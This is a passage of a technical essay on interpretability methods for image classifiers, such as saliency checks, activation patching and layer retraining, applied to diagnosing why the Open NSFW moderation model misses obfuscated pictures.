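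Analyzing only one layer is faster and easier to apply to other networks, but it cannot show where the disturbance started. The visible area also depends on a user-adjustable threshold, and enlarging the map only approximates the pixels that influenced the channel. Li and colleagues chose this approximation because the more exact method requires rerunning the network with a patch of noise at every position.

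### Testing the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for heatmaps. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first. If the heatmap stays the same, it doesn't depend on the learned weights and so cannot explain what the network learned. The other test trains a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

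Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a refinement of the deconvolutional method that also discards negative gradients, failed. Its maps hardly changed after the weights were randomized, and many resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the effect to convolution. In a one-layer network, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby activations are positive, and that pattern changes at edges whatever the weights are.

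Looking at the maps was a poor way to tell which methods passed. Maps that multiply the gradient by the image still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of their values no longer matched those in the original maps. Grad-CAM passed, but on one index of structural similarity its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

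*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of the verdict, reporting that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the pictures used. When a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight the object, for different reasons. The paper instead used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test.

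Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the heatmaps of a new type of transformer, finds little similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the model uses the highlighted areas. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong area.

Feature visualisations need a different test, because they describe a channel and not its response to a particular picture. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the channel responds as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the result can look like fur or feathers even if the channel doesn't detect them. They modified Inception-V1, a convolutional network, by adding a small circuit that distinguished photographs from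 visualisations in progress and switched behaviour accordingly. They could then make the visualisations show anything, including the *Mona Lisa*, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified network, since few people would sabotage one in this way. If a visualisation for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same channels as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, the activations from the visualisation resembled those from cat photographs only about as much as activations from photographs of unrelated things did. The similarity increased only in the last third. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

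Their mathematical argument applies to obfuscation. Unless a function is very simple, knowing which input maximises it gives almost no information about its value for other inputs. An obfuscated picture usually produces a weak or distorted response, far from the channel's maximum, so a visualisation of the maximising input gives little indication of how the channel will respond to that picture.

### The channel that changes most

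Even an accurate measurement of change can point to the wrong channel. Suppose an obfuscation alters four of the 1,024 channel averages that enter Open NSFW's final layer and leaves the rest alone. The values here are invented:

| Channel | Clean average | Altered average | Change | Weight $v_k$ | Effect on $a_1-a_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5.0 | +4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 | 3 | −1.8 |
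| C | 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

A clean picture with a difference of 2.5 has a score of 0.92. If altering the picture lowers the difference to 0.7, the score falls to 0.67, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.8 no longer flags it.

Channel A accounts for about two thirds of the total change, and it would stand out in a side-by-side display and rank first by normalised difference. But it has the same weight in the "safe" and "unsafe" sums, so it doesn't affect the score. The effects of C and D cancel. The whole loss in score comes from B, which has the smallest relative change of the four and accounts for only a tenth of the total change.

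The last column here is easy to calculate because the classifier bases its decision on a weighted sum of these averages. A channel in the first layer affects the decision through dozens of further convolutions and rectifications, so no single weight describes its effect. To measure that effect, a researcher has to replace the channel's values for the altered picture with those from the clean one, rerun the remaining layers, and see whether the score recovers.

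## Experiments that alter or retrain one layer

An intervention changes one channel and keeps the rest of that layer as it was, so any change in the score comes from that channel. Comparing feature maps can't show which channels lowered the score, because a channel can change a great deal without influencing the decision.

### Swapping channels

Coppola and Lee ran this experiment on the first convolutional layer of three object classifiers. They split each network in two: $g_A$ turns the picture into the first layer's feature maps, and $g_B$ turns those maps into category scores. A clean picture $x$ gives the maps $h=g_A(x)$, and its perturbed version $x'$ gives $h'=g_A(x')$. They then mixed the two:

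$$h^{\Phi}=m\,h+(1-m)\,h'$$

$\Phi$ is the set of channels to replace, and the mask $m$ is 0 in those channels and 1 in the others. In a layer with four channels, replacing only the second gives $h_1, h'_2, h_3, h_4$. The rest of the network then runs on this mixture as usual.

Two measures describe the effect, averaged over many pictures. One is the size of the change in the category scores before softmax, and the other is the loss of accuracy:

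$$\text{AEL}_\Phi=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|g_B(h)-g_B(h^{\Phi})\bigr\|_2,\qquad \text{AEA}_\Phi=1-\Pr\bigl[\text{the mixture gives the right category}\bigr]$$

The second formula starts from 1 because Coppola and Lee used only pictures that the network classified correctly when clean. To rate a single channel, they averaged each measure over every set of a given size that contains that channel. Sixteen channels form 560 sets of three, and each channel is in 105 of them.

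They made most of the perturbations with Auto-PGD, a gradient-based search. It could change each value by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 in the colour pictures, and by much more in the handwritten digits. Perturbing the whole picture reduced all three networks' accuracy to zero. Replacing only some of the first-layer channels had these effects:

| Pictures | Network | Channels replaced | Largest loss of accuracy |
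|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 7s | Four convolutional layers | 7 of 16 | Over 70 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 1 of 16 | 19 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 3 of 16 | 98 points |
| Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet | EfficientNetV2 | 4 of 32 | Over 50 points |

Altering most sets of three channels in the CIFAR-10 network had little effect, so the damage depended on which channels were in the set. The worst set reduced accuracy by far more than the single-channel results would suggest, since three losses of 19 points add up to only 57. This could happen without any interaction between the channels, because accuracy changes only when a decision changes, and three shifts that are each too small to change a decision may be large enough together.

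Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 test with two other methods, Carlini & Wagner and HopSkipJump. When the whole picture was perturbed, these were almost as effective as Auto-PGD, reducing accuracy to 0.4% and 1.9%. But in the swapping test, they caused comparable losses only when nearly all 16 channels were replaced. A likely reason is that both methods search for the smallest change that alters the classification, so the perturbed picture is only barely misclassified and a few clean channels are enough to restore the correct label. The channel sets that changed the scores most were largely the same for all three methods.

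The most vulnerable channels also tended to have filters with larger weights. Coppola and Lee suggest that larger weights amplify the disturbance. However, a ResNet normally divides each channel by its stored standard deviation right after the convolution, which cancels any difference in scale between filters. Large weights may therefore indicate something else, such as a channel that later layers depend on heavily.

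These results concern optimised perturbations of object classifiers, not obfuscation of moderation models. All three methods search for changes that fool the network under test, so their agreement doesn't show that blur or a sticker would act through the same channels. The measure of score changes would also need adjusting for a moderation model. If a swap raises both of Open NSFW's sums, $a_0$ and $a_1$, by 2, the measure gives 2.8 even though the score doesn't change. Using the signed change in $a_1-a_0$ avoids this.

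### Testing an obfuscated image in both directions

Coppola and Lee inserted disturbed channels into clean runs. The reverse is also possible, and the two can give different answers, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain. Activation patching is the general name for replacing activations in one run of a network with those from another. Their guide is about language models, but the procedure carries over to an obfuscated picture:

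1. Run the network on the clean picture and save the activations of the chosen layer.
2. Do the same with the obfuscated version.
3. Run the clean picture again with some channels replaced by their disturbed versions, and see whether detection breaks.
4. Run the obfuscated picture again with the same channels replaced by their clean versions, and see whether detection recovers.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, suggests dividing the effect of a swap by the gap between the two original runs. With $d$ for the difference $a_1-a_0$, the share recovered in step 4 is

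$$R=\frac{d_{\text{mixed}}-d_{\text{obfuscated}}}{d_{\text{clean}}-d_{\text{obfuscated}}}$$

The four invented channels from the end of the previous section show how this works. The clean picture had a difference of 2.5 and the altered one 0.7. Restoring clean values in the altered run gives:

| Channels restored | Difference | Score | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0% |
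| A | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0% |
| B | 2.5 | 0.92 | 100% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.55 | −28% |
| D | 1.2 | 0.77 | 28% |
| B and D | 3.0 | 0.95 | 128% |

The result for C is negative because the alteration had increased C's evidence for "unsafe", and restoring the clean value removes that increase. At a threshold of 0.8, restoring D alone would not flag the picture, so a test that recorded only decisions would miss D's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against such all-or-nothing measures for this reason, and generally prefer the difference between the scores before softmax.

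These channels feed directly into a weighted sum, so the reverse test agrees: putting B's altered value into the clean run lowers the difference by the same 1.8. In earlier layers the two directions can disagree. Suppose channels P and Q both fall from 3 to 1 when someone obfuscates the picture, and consider two invented detectors that use them:

$$d_{\text{both}}=2\max(0,\,P+Q-4)-1,\qquad d_{\text{either}}=2\min\bigl(2,\,\max(0,\,P+Q-2)\bigr)-1$$

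| Run | P | Q | Detector that needs both | Detector that needs either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Obfuscated | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Clean, with disturbed P | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Obfuscated, with clean P | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

A difference of 3 gives a score of 0.95, and a difference of −1 gives 0.27. If the detector needs both channels, disturbing P is enough to break detection, but restoring P alone does not bring it back. If either channel is enough, restoring P alone brings detection back, but disturbing P alone does not break it. A researcher who only disturbed P, or only restored it, would wrongly conclude that P was irrelevant to one of the detectors.

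If copying disturbed channels into a clean run makes the detector fail, the detector depends on those channels being intact, at least while everything else in the layer is normal. If copying clean channels into an obfuscated run restores detection, the detector can work despite the damage that remains in the other channels. A set of channels that passes both tests is a strong candidate for explaining the failure, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that other parts of a network may have the same effect, so a successful swap doesn't show that the set is the only mechanism.

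Replacing every activation at a point through which all information passes, such as the output of any residual block in Open NSFW, with those from the clean image trivially restores the exact clean score, so only partial replacements are informative. Even these tend to appear more successful in late layers, because a clean late channel already reflects clean computation in every earlier layer, so it helps to compare the chosen channels with random sets of the same size in the same layer.

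Recovery can also be spurious. If the clean difference is 3 and the obfuscated one is −1, a swap that disrupts the network and pushes the difference towards 0 will seem to recover up to 25% of the loss. Inserting channels from an unrelated clean picture is a useful control. If they help as much as channels from the matching clean picture, the swap has not restored anything specific to that picture.

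Researchers have begun to use related tests on images. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes swaps in both directions between a picture of two objects and a copy with one removed, in a transformer trained to count. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) comes closer to moderation. It swaps states between safe and unsafe runs of models that combine vision and language, one layer at a time, at four strengths:

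$$\tilde a=(1-\epsilon)\,a_{\text{unsafe}}+\epsilon\,a_{\text{safe}},\qquad \epsilon\in\{0.25,\,0.5,\,0.75,\,1\}$$

Graded swaps would also be useful for studying obfuscation, because they can show whether a classification changes gradually or suddenly. The intervention should be the same at each depth so that the depths can be compared fairly. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this with image classifiers by removing the same visual cue separately at each depth.

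### Mixtures that no picture produces

A swap can also create a combination of activations that the network would never compute from a real picture. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. In their simplest case, a category's normal activations for two channels fill a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Enough swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

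An unnatural mixture is harmless if its unusual features don't affect the later layers. It becomes a problem when it activates a route through the network that ordinary pictures never activate, because the score may then recover for a reason unrelated to how the network normally detects the content.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how swapping a chosen combination of activations between two inputs, instead of whole channels, can change the output through activations that normally stay constant. The combination may contain one part that differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, and another that affects the output but normally doesn't vary. When the two are swapped together, the difference in the first part changes the second, which changes the output.

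*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether such false successes can be detected. Liu and Chen planted hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on every test sentence but could respond to the unusual states that interventions create. Liu and Chen switched the routes off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them. Across 1.4 million interventions, two common measures of how unusual the altered activations were did little to identify the false successes. The area under the ROC curve was never above 0.62, and on one of the two tasks it was always below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

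Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each activation in those layers to the range it had in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The check identified false successes well (0.82 to 1.00) when the hidden route pushed individual activations out of range, but it was unreliable when every activation stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

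False successes were rare in some models that Liu and Chen had not modified. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task, for a method that searches for an effective intervention while avoiding the expected route. Swapping channels chosen in advance involves no such search, but picking the best of several hundred sets of channels is a search, so it is safer to confirm the chosen set on new pictures. None of these models was convolutional, so the rates could be quite different in an image classifier.

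This test is better suited to obfuscations that leave the content in place, such as blur, noise, tints and stickers, because the clean and disturbed feature maps line up. Rotation and perspective changes move the content. A mixture of an upright and a rotated picture would contain edges from both arrangements, and a swap could fail for that reason alone.

### Does the picture still contain the information?

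Retraining intervenes on weights instead of activations. If retraining the entire network doesn't restore recognition, the obfuscation may have destroyed the information, in which case looking for a faulty layer would be pointless.

McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, studied blurring and pixelation meant to protect people's privacy. Pixelation divides a picture into squares and fills each with its average colour. They trained a separate convolutional network for each obfuscation and tested it on new pictures altered in the same way:

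| Pictures | Random guess | Unaltered | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects, 4-pixel squares | 10% | 89.6% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 objects, 16-pixel squares | 10% | 89.6% | 31.8% |
| 530 celebrities, 16-pixel squares | 0.2% | 75.5% | 57.6% |
| 40 faces, 16-pixel squares | 2.5% | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| 40 faces, YouTube's blur | 2.5% | 95.0% | 57.8% |

Pixelating CIFAR-10 pictures with squares 16 pixels wide leaves just four blocks of colour, yet the network was still three times as accurate as guessing. McPherson and colleagues say that they themselves could not identify the blurred faces. The set of 40 faces has only 80 test photographs, so the apparent gain from pixelation amounts to a single photograph.

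If networks can recognise pictures that people cannot, missing information is unlikely to be the reason a moderation classifier fails on a picture that people understand easily. McPherson and colleagues trained every layer, so their experiment doesn't show which layers need to change. Each of their networks also dealt with only one known obfuscation. Training on 19 obfuscations protected Stimberg and colleagues' models much less against new obfuscations than against those 19.

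### Replacing the normalisation statistics

A much smaller repair leaves all the learned weights alone. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored means and variances, which stop fitting when a distortion shifts a channel's values. They computed new ones from $n$ distorted pictures without labels, and could blend them with the old:

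$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

The variance follows the same rule, and $N$ sets how much weight the stored values get. If a channel's mean was 2 in training and is 3.5 across eight noisy pictures, the blended mean with $N=16$ is 2.5.

ImageNet-C is a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. On this set, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7% with entirely new batch normalization statistics, and to 48.6% using groups of only eight pictures. Its error relative to an older network, AlexNet, fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. All 25 ImageNet models tested improved, usually by about 10 points on this relative measure. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reports a similar improvement from work done at about the same time.

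Schneider and colleagues infer that the corrupted pictures still contain the features the network needs. That seems right for the part of the lost accuracy that the new statistics recovered. But a ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, so the corruptions lowered its accuracy by about 37 points, and the new statistics recovered less than a third of that. These figures don't support their other conclusion, that shifted means and variances can explain most of the loss. Replacing the statistics one layer at a time would show where the mismatch reduced accuracy, but Schneider and colleagues replaced them in every layer at once.

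The repair depends on many pictures having the same distortion. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, it lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Uploads to a platform are similarly mixed, and most are not obfuscated, so statistics computed from the whole stream would barely change. The gain also vanished for networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures.

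For diagnosis, a researcher can collect pictures with the same obfuscation, but should include permitted ones in roughly the same proportion as in training. If every picture in the group is explicit, subtracting the group's mean removes some of what explicit pictures have in common, which alone could lower the score.

### Retraining one block

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, retrained one block of layers on a small set of labelled pictures and froze the rest. For distorted pictures, the first block worked best, even better than retraining the whole network:

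| Distorted pictures | No retraining | All layers | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |

The proposed explanation is that retraining every layer on a few pictures overwrites useful knowledge in layers that were already suitable. The advantage of retraining only part of the network shrank with more training pictures. Updating every layer was riskier when networks adapted to a stream of unlabelled pictures. On ImageNet-C, it cut accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while updating only the first block raised accuracy to 49.0%.

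Lee and colleagues also prove, for a simple two-layer network, that the first layer can completely undo any invertible linear change to the input. Colour inversion, which turns each value $x$ into $1-x$, is an easy example. A first-layer filter gives its original output again if all its weights change sign and its constant increases by their original sum:

$$b+\sum_i w_i x_i=\Bigl(b+\sum_i w_i\Bigr)+\sum_i(-w_i)(1-x_i)$$

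(This ignores the zeros the layer adds around the edge of the picture.) Some obfuscations cannot be reversed. Greyscale discards the colours, and the 3-by-3 box blur completely removes stripes that repeat every three pixels, so no choice of first-layer weights can restore the lost colours or stripes.

The inversion example also shows that the best layer to repair need not be the one where the error arose. The first layer applies its weights correctly to an inverted picture, and the error may arise when a later layer processes the output. Retraining the first layer works because it prevents the inversion from changing the input to later layers.

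To see how well a repair can locate a fault, Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network, then retrained each part in turn. The table gives the resulting accuracy:

| Part retrained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Block 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
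| Block 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Retraining the damaged part was the best repair in the first three cases. When the damage was in the last layer, retraining block 3 worked just as well as retraining the last layer, so the test could not distinguish between the two. Retraining all layers worked nearly as well as retraining only the damaged part, except when the damage was in block 1.

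Comparisons between layers also need a baseline. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) tests all 35 ways of choosing three of a network's seven layer groups for a targeted correction. The results differed from no correction by at most about 0.2 percentage points, so a small gain from one selection could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues found a much larger advantage of 2.9 points on CIFAR-10, which is also well above the variation between their repeated runs.

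In their other tests, retraining the middle blocks worked best when the categories contained new kinds of object, and retraining the last layer when the link between features and labels had changed. Moderation models could be tested for a similar pattern. If blur and noise mainly damage early features, retraining the first block should help most against those distortions, while pictures embedded in another scene may need changes in later blocks.

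Transformers might not follow the same pattern. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) tracks how strongly each layer's activations indicate the correct category in models retrained on blurred or noisy pictures. The models retrained on the strongest distortions showed an advantage only in the middle to late layers. This is compatible with the results of Lee and colleagues, because a correction in an early layer may not visibly affect the category until later layers have combined its features. The paper doesn't establish whether those later layers cause the improvement. Swapping activations between the original and retrained models, one layer at a time, could test this.

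## What layer-level analysis can and cannot explain

Yuan and colleagues did not spell out how changes in the first layer lead Open NSFW to miss a picture, but their argument seems to be:

1. Obfuscation degrades the edge features that the first layer extracts.
2. The classifier needs those features to recognise explicit content.
3. The degradation therefore causes the classifier to miss the picture.

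Part of this explanation is probably right, but the feature maps are relevant only to step 1, and they come from a single picture.

### Testing the premises

Step 1 holds best for noise, blur and transparency, which weaken or hide the responses of an edge filter. Yuan and colleagues could have tested it more strongly, because they had 250 clean pictures, 5,000 altered versions and Open NSFW's scores for all of them. If degraded edges cause misses, then among pictures altered in the same way, those with the most degraded edge responses should generally show the largest drops in score. Failing to find this pattern would cast doubt on the explanation. A positive result would still be only a correlation, since a low-contrast picture might lose its edges and its skin texture together.

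Step 2 is trivially true in one sense, because the later layers receive only what passes through the first. If a program set all 64 of the first layer's feature maps to zero, Open NSFW would give every picture the same score. Step 2 is informative only if it means that the classifier needs particular edges at roughly their original strength. Scores fell under strong blur, which supports this reading. But they also fell under a green tint, which leaves outlines in place, so the classifier probably relies on more than edges.

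Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a clean picture has a difference $a_1-a_0$ of 4.6 (a score of 0.99), and obfuscation lowers it to 0.4 (a score of 0.60). Weaker edges account for 0.8 of the loss and a false texture for the other 3.4. Restoring the edges would raise the difference to 1.2 and the score to 0.77, which is still below a threshold of 0.8. Removing the false texture would raise the score to 0.98. The edges are degraded and the classifier uses them, but it would have missed the picture even with its edges intact. The argument also needs to show that the classifier would have flagged the picture if obfuscation had left the edges alone. Testing that requires an intervention.

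The best defence of the explanation is based on the network's structure. The later layers receive only the first layer's output, so an obfuscation can lower the score only by changing that output. In this sense, the change in the first layer causes the miss, and no experiment is needed to show it. Some later results also point to the early layers. In the 2022 experiments on surgical fine-tuning, retraining the first block worked best for distorted pictures. Stimberg and colleagues suggest that vision transformers and ConvNeXt may have done better on their benchmark because the first layer of these networks cuts the picture into patches, which earlier research had found more robust to optimised perturbations.

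The structural point is sound, but it applies equally to the pixels and to the output of every residual block, so it gives no reason to single out edges over the rest of the first layer's output, such as responses to colour. The later results are suggestive at most, because the best layer to repair may not be the one where the error arose, and the networks that split images into patches also differed from the others in pretraining.

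### Four objections

Seeing a feature map change doesn't show that the change mattered. Coppola and Lee make this criticism of research that ranks channels by their sensitivity to perturbations, which they say mainly reveals correlations. The same objection means that the 2019 comparison could not have established the first-layer explanation, though that explanation may still be true.

Networks that Stimberg and colleagues trained on examples of obfuscated pictures learned to classify them, so such pictures usually still contain enough information to classify them. But the training changed every layer, including the first, so this result doesn't show that enough information survives in the output of Open NSFW's own first layer.

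To test whether a layer's degraded features still contain enough information for detection, a researcher could freeze the network through that layer and retrain only the later layers on obfuscated pictures. If detection recovered, the features would have been good enough, and the original later layers would have been using them badly. The early layers at least have room for the information to survive, since the first convolution turns 150,528 input values into 802,816 activations and max pooling leaves 200,704, still more than the input. However, rectification discards the negative activations.

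A defender of the first-layer explanation could accept this and claim only that the features are too degraded for Open NSFW as Yahoo trained it. That is more plausible than claiming that obfuscation destroys the information. But then much of the explanation lies in the training rather than the first layer, because Yahoo never trained the later layers to use such features.

Occlusion and rotation don't fit the edge account well, because neither has to weaken edges across the picture. Yuan and colleagues say that a sticker hides the key area, and that a rotation defeats features that work only at certain angles. They attribute the effect of colour changes to the detectors' use of skin colour. Of the 5,897 obfuscation labels in their 2018 collection, 2,760 (47%) are for occlusion, rotation or colour change. Extending the edge account to stickers, which do remove the edges beneath them, would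 add nothing to the observation that they hide something.

The explanation may not apply to other detectors either. In the 250-picture test, one detector was more robust to blur and transparency, the other to noise. The response curves had similar shapes, which is some evidence of a common weakness, but different mechanisms can produce similar curves. The three commercial services that Alecci and colleagues tested differed much more in their response to colour inversion.

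Knowing a service's architecture wouldn't be enough to tell which features it depends on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access for AI auditors, points out that models with the same architecture, or the same training data, can still differ in accuracy and robustness. A service built on the same 50-layer design as Open NSFW could depend on different features.

For now, the first-layer explanation is best treated as a hypothesis about noise, blur and transparency in one network.

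### Five questions about a miss

Asking why a classifier missed a picture can mean at least five different things, and each calls for its own evidence:

| Question | Evidence needed | Methods that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Where do activations change? | Clean and altered versions of the same pictures, compared with normal variation between pictures | Feature maps, normalised differences, CKA |
| Which changes alter the score? | The effect on $a_1-a_0$ of changing chosen channels, with controls | Channel swaps in both directions; in the final layer, the weights themselves |
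| Why did training produce that dependence? | Networks trained with and without the suspected cause, several runs of each | Controlled retraining, guided by a look at the training data |
| Does the finding hold for other images and models? | The same result on new pictures, other training runs and other designs | Repeated swaps where weights are available, queries elsewhere |
| Will a repair generalise? | Results on obfuscations left out of the repair, and on permitted pictures | Held-out tests before and after the repair |

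Inspecting a trained network can suggest why it came to depend on a feature, but can't confirm the explanation. Confirming Compton's explanation for the red-lips error, for example, would require retraining the network, as Yuan and colleagues did with Malèna's classifier when they varied the permitted pictures. Nobody outside Yahoo can do this for Open NSFW because its training set hasn't been released.

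Qu and colleagues attribute differences in how classifiers perform on photographs and AI-generated images partly to distribution shift, noting that a classifier trained on AI-generated unsafe images did better on such images than those trained on real photographs. This inference is reasonable, but comparing existing classifiers is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because they also differ in other ways. Isolating the cause would require retraining the same design on each kind of image.

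Whether a finding holds for other images is partly a matter of sample size. If a pattern appears in all $n$ randomly chosen pictures, the 95% upper limit on the share of pictures that lack it is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a layer-level pattern appears in every picture of a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of all pictures that lack it is 26% for a sample of ten and 3% for a hundred. For one picture, as in the 2019 comparison of feature maps, the limit is 95%. Testing more pictures on one model doesn't show whether the pattern holds in other models, which need their own tests.

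A repair can work even if nobody understands the failure, and a repair based on a correct diagnosis may work only for the distortion studied. Stimberg and colleagues trained networks on all but one of their training obfuscations. Leaving out *LineShift*, which shifts lines of the picture, significantly lowered accuracy on the held-out *ColorPatternOverlay*, whereas the remaining obfuscations made up for leaving out *StyleTransfer*. The value of adding an obfuscation to the training set therefore depends on which others it contains. Layer-level inspection might help predict this if obfuscations that disturb the same channels benefit from the same training, but that would need testing.

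### Diagnosing one missed picture

Suppose a moderator finds an explicit photograph that a platform's classifier, Open NSFW with a threshold of 0.8, has missed. The picture is noisy and has an advertiser's contact details in one corner. The numbers that follow are invented. The easiest checks come first, because many misses have causes outside the network's layers.

**Policy and scope.** The investigator first asks whether the rules forbid the picture and whether the classifier was built to find such pictures. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a study of harmful output from image generators, the image classifiers evaluated caught 99.5% of unsafe pictures in the sexual category but only 58.8% in the violent one. According to the paper, a safety checker that focuses on sexual content can be expected to miss pictures that break other rules. *KidsNanny* notes that classifiers working only from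 visual signals also can't detect a threat conveyed by words inside a picture. Here the photograph is explicit and the rules forbid it, so this is a real miss.

Reviewers may disagree about a borderline picture, and a benchmark's labels may not match the platform's rules. For example, *SafeVision* counts a picture as unsafe if one of its baseline detectors finds any weapon in it, which would include a sword in a museum. Alecci and colleagues avoided relying on dataset labels partly because earlier work had reported mislabelled pictures in *UnsafeBench*. In this case, two reviewers working from the written rule agree that the photograph is a violation.

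A miss can come from another part of the system, because a picture may never reach the classifier. In Malèna's test, most misses came from the text-finding step, two from the step that locates people, and only ten from the explicit-content classifier. The investigator reruns the stored file through the platform's preparation steps and gets a score of 0.40, the same as in the log.

*MONET* (2026), a paper on a large image dataset, shows examples from successive score ranges of two nudity detectors, and the content passes gradually from safe to explicit. Any threshold therefore separates some pictures that are almost alike. In this case, however, an undistorted copy of the photograph from the platform's records scores 0.95, while the noisy upload scored so low that even a threshold of 0.5 wouldn't have caught it. The threshold would have been the most useful place to look if the two scores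 had been close, such as 0.82 for the clean photograph and 0.78 for the noisy one.

The difference $a_1-a_0$ falls from 3.0 in the clean copy to −0.4 in the upload. Adding only the contact details to the clean copy lowers it to 2.8, while adding only similar noise lowers it to −0.2, so the noise causes most of the drop. Twenty samples of random noise of the same strength all make the classifier miss the image, which means the effect doesn't depend on one specially computed pattern.

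Only now does it make sense to look at the layers. Feature maps show false edges all over the background. From a separate set of pictures, the investigator has already chosen the 12 first-layer channels that respond most strongly to noise. Replacing channel values in the noisy run gives these results:

| Replacement in the noisy run | Difference | Score | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
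| None | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Clean values in the 12 channels | 2.0 | 0.88 | 71% |
| Clean values in 12 random channels, typical result | 0.1 | 0.52 | 15% |
| Values from an unrelated clean picture in the 12 channels | −0.1 | 0.48 | 9% |
| Clean values in the 12 channels, background only | 1.6 | 0.83 | 59% |
| Clean values in the 12 channels, body only | 0.1 | 0.52 | 15% |

Restoring the 12 channels brings detection back, while the two controls recover little. Putting the noisy values of the 12 channels into the clean run lowers the difference from 3.0 to 0.9 and the score to 0.71, low enough to cause a miss.

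The last two rows distinguish between two explanations that the feature maps could not. Restoring the background helps far more than restoring the body, so the main problem is the false response in the background. If noise had caused the miss by hiding the body's outline, restoring the body should have helped most. The phrase "degraded edge features" would cover both explanations. Joining clean and noisy areas creates an artificial border in the feature maps, which may have affected the result. The investigator could check this by repeating the test with the border moved.

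One picture could be unusual, so the investigator adds similar noise to other explicit photographs until there are 120 that the classifier flags when clean and misses when noisy. Restoring the same 12 channels makes the classifier flag 90 of the noisy versions, or 75%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

The experiment supports the conclusion that, at this threshold, three quarters of this model's misses on such noisy photographs occur because 12 first-layer channels respond falsely to noise, and that in the original upload the false response was mainly in the background. It doesn't explain the other quarter of the misses, or why training made the later layers so sensitive to these channels. It also doesn't show whether retraining on noisy pictures would help against a brick texture, or how many permitted pictures the repaired classifier would wrongly flag.

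### What outsiders can learn about a closed service

An investigator without access to the weights could do most of this diagnosis, up to the inspection of the feature maps. They could use queries to compare clean and altered pictures, separate the effect of the noise from that of the text, and repeat the test with new noise. This is harder if the service returns only a yes-or-no decision, because the small effect of the contact details wouldn't show.

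Queries to a closed service can also test predictions from an open model. If background noise affects Open NSFW more than noise on the body does, an auditor can submit pictures with noise in only one of those areas and see whether the closed service responds the same way. Agreement would suggest a similar dependence on the background, but it wouldn't show that the same kind of channel is responsible, or that the service uses convolutional channels at all.

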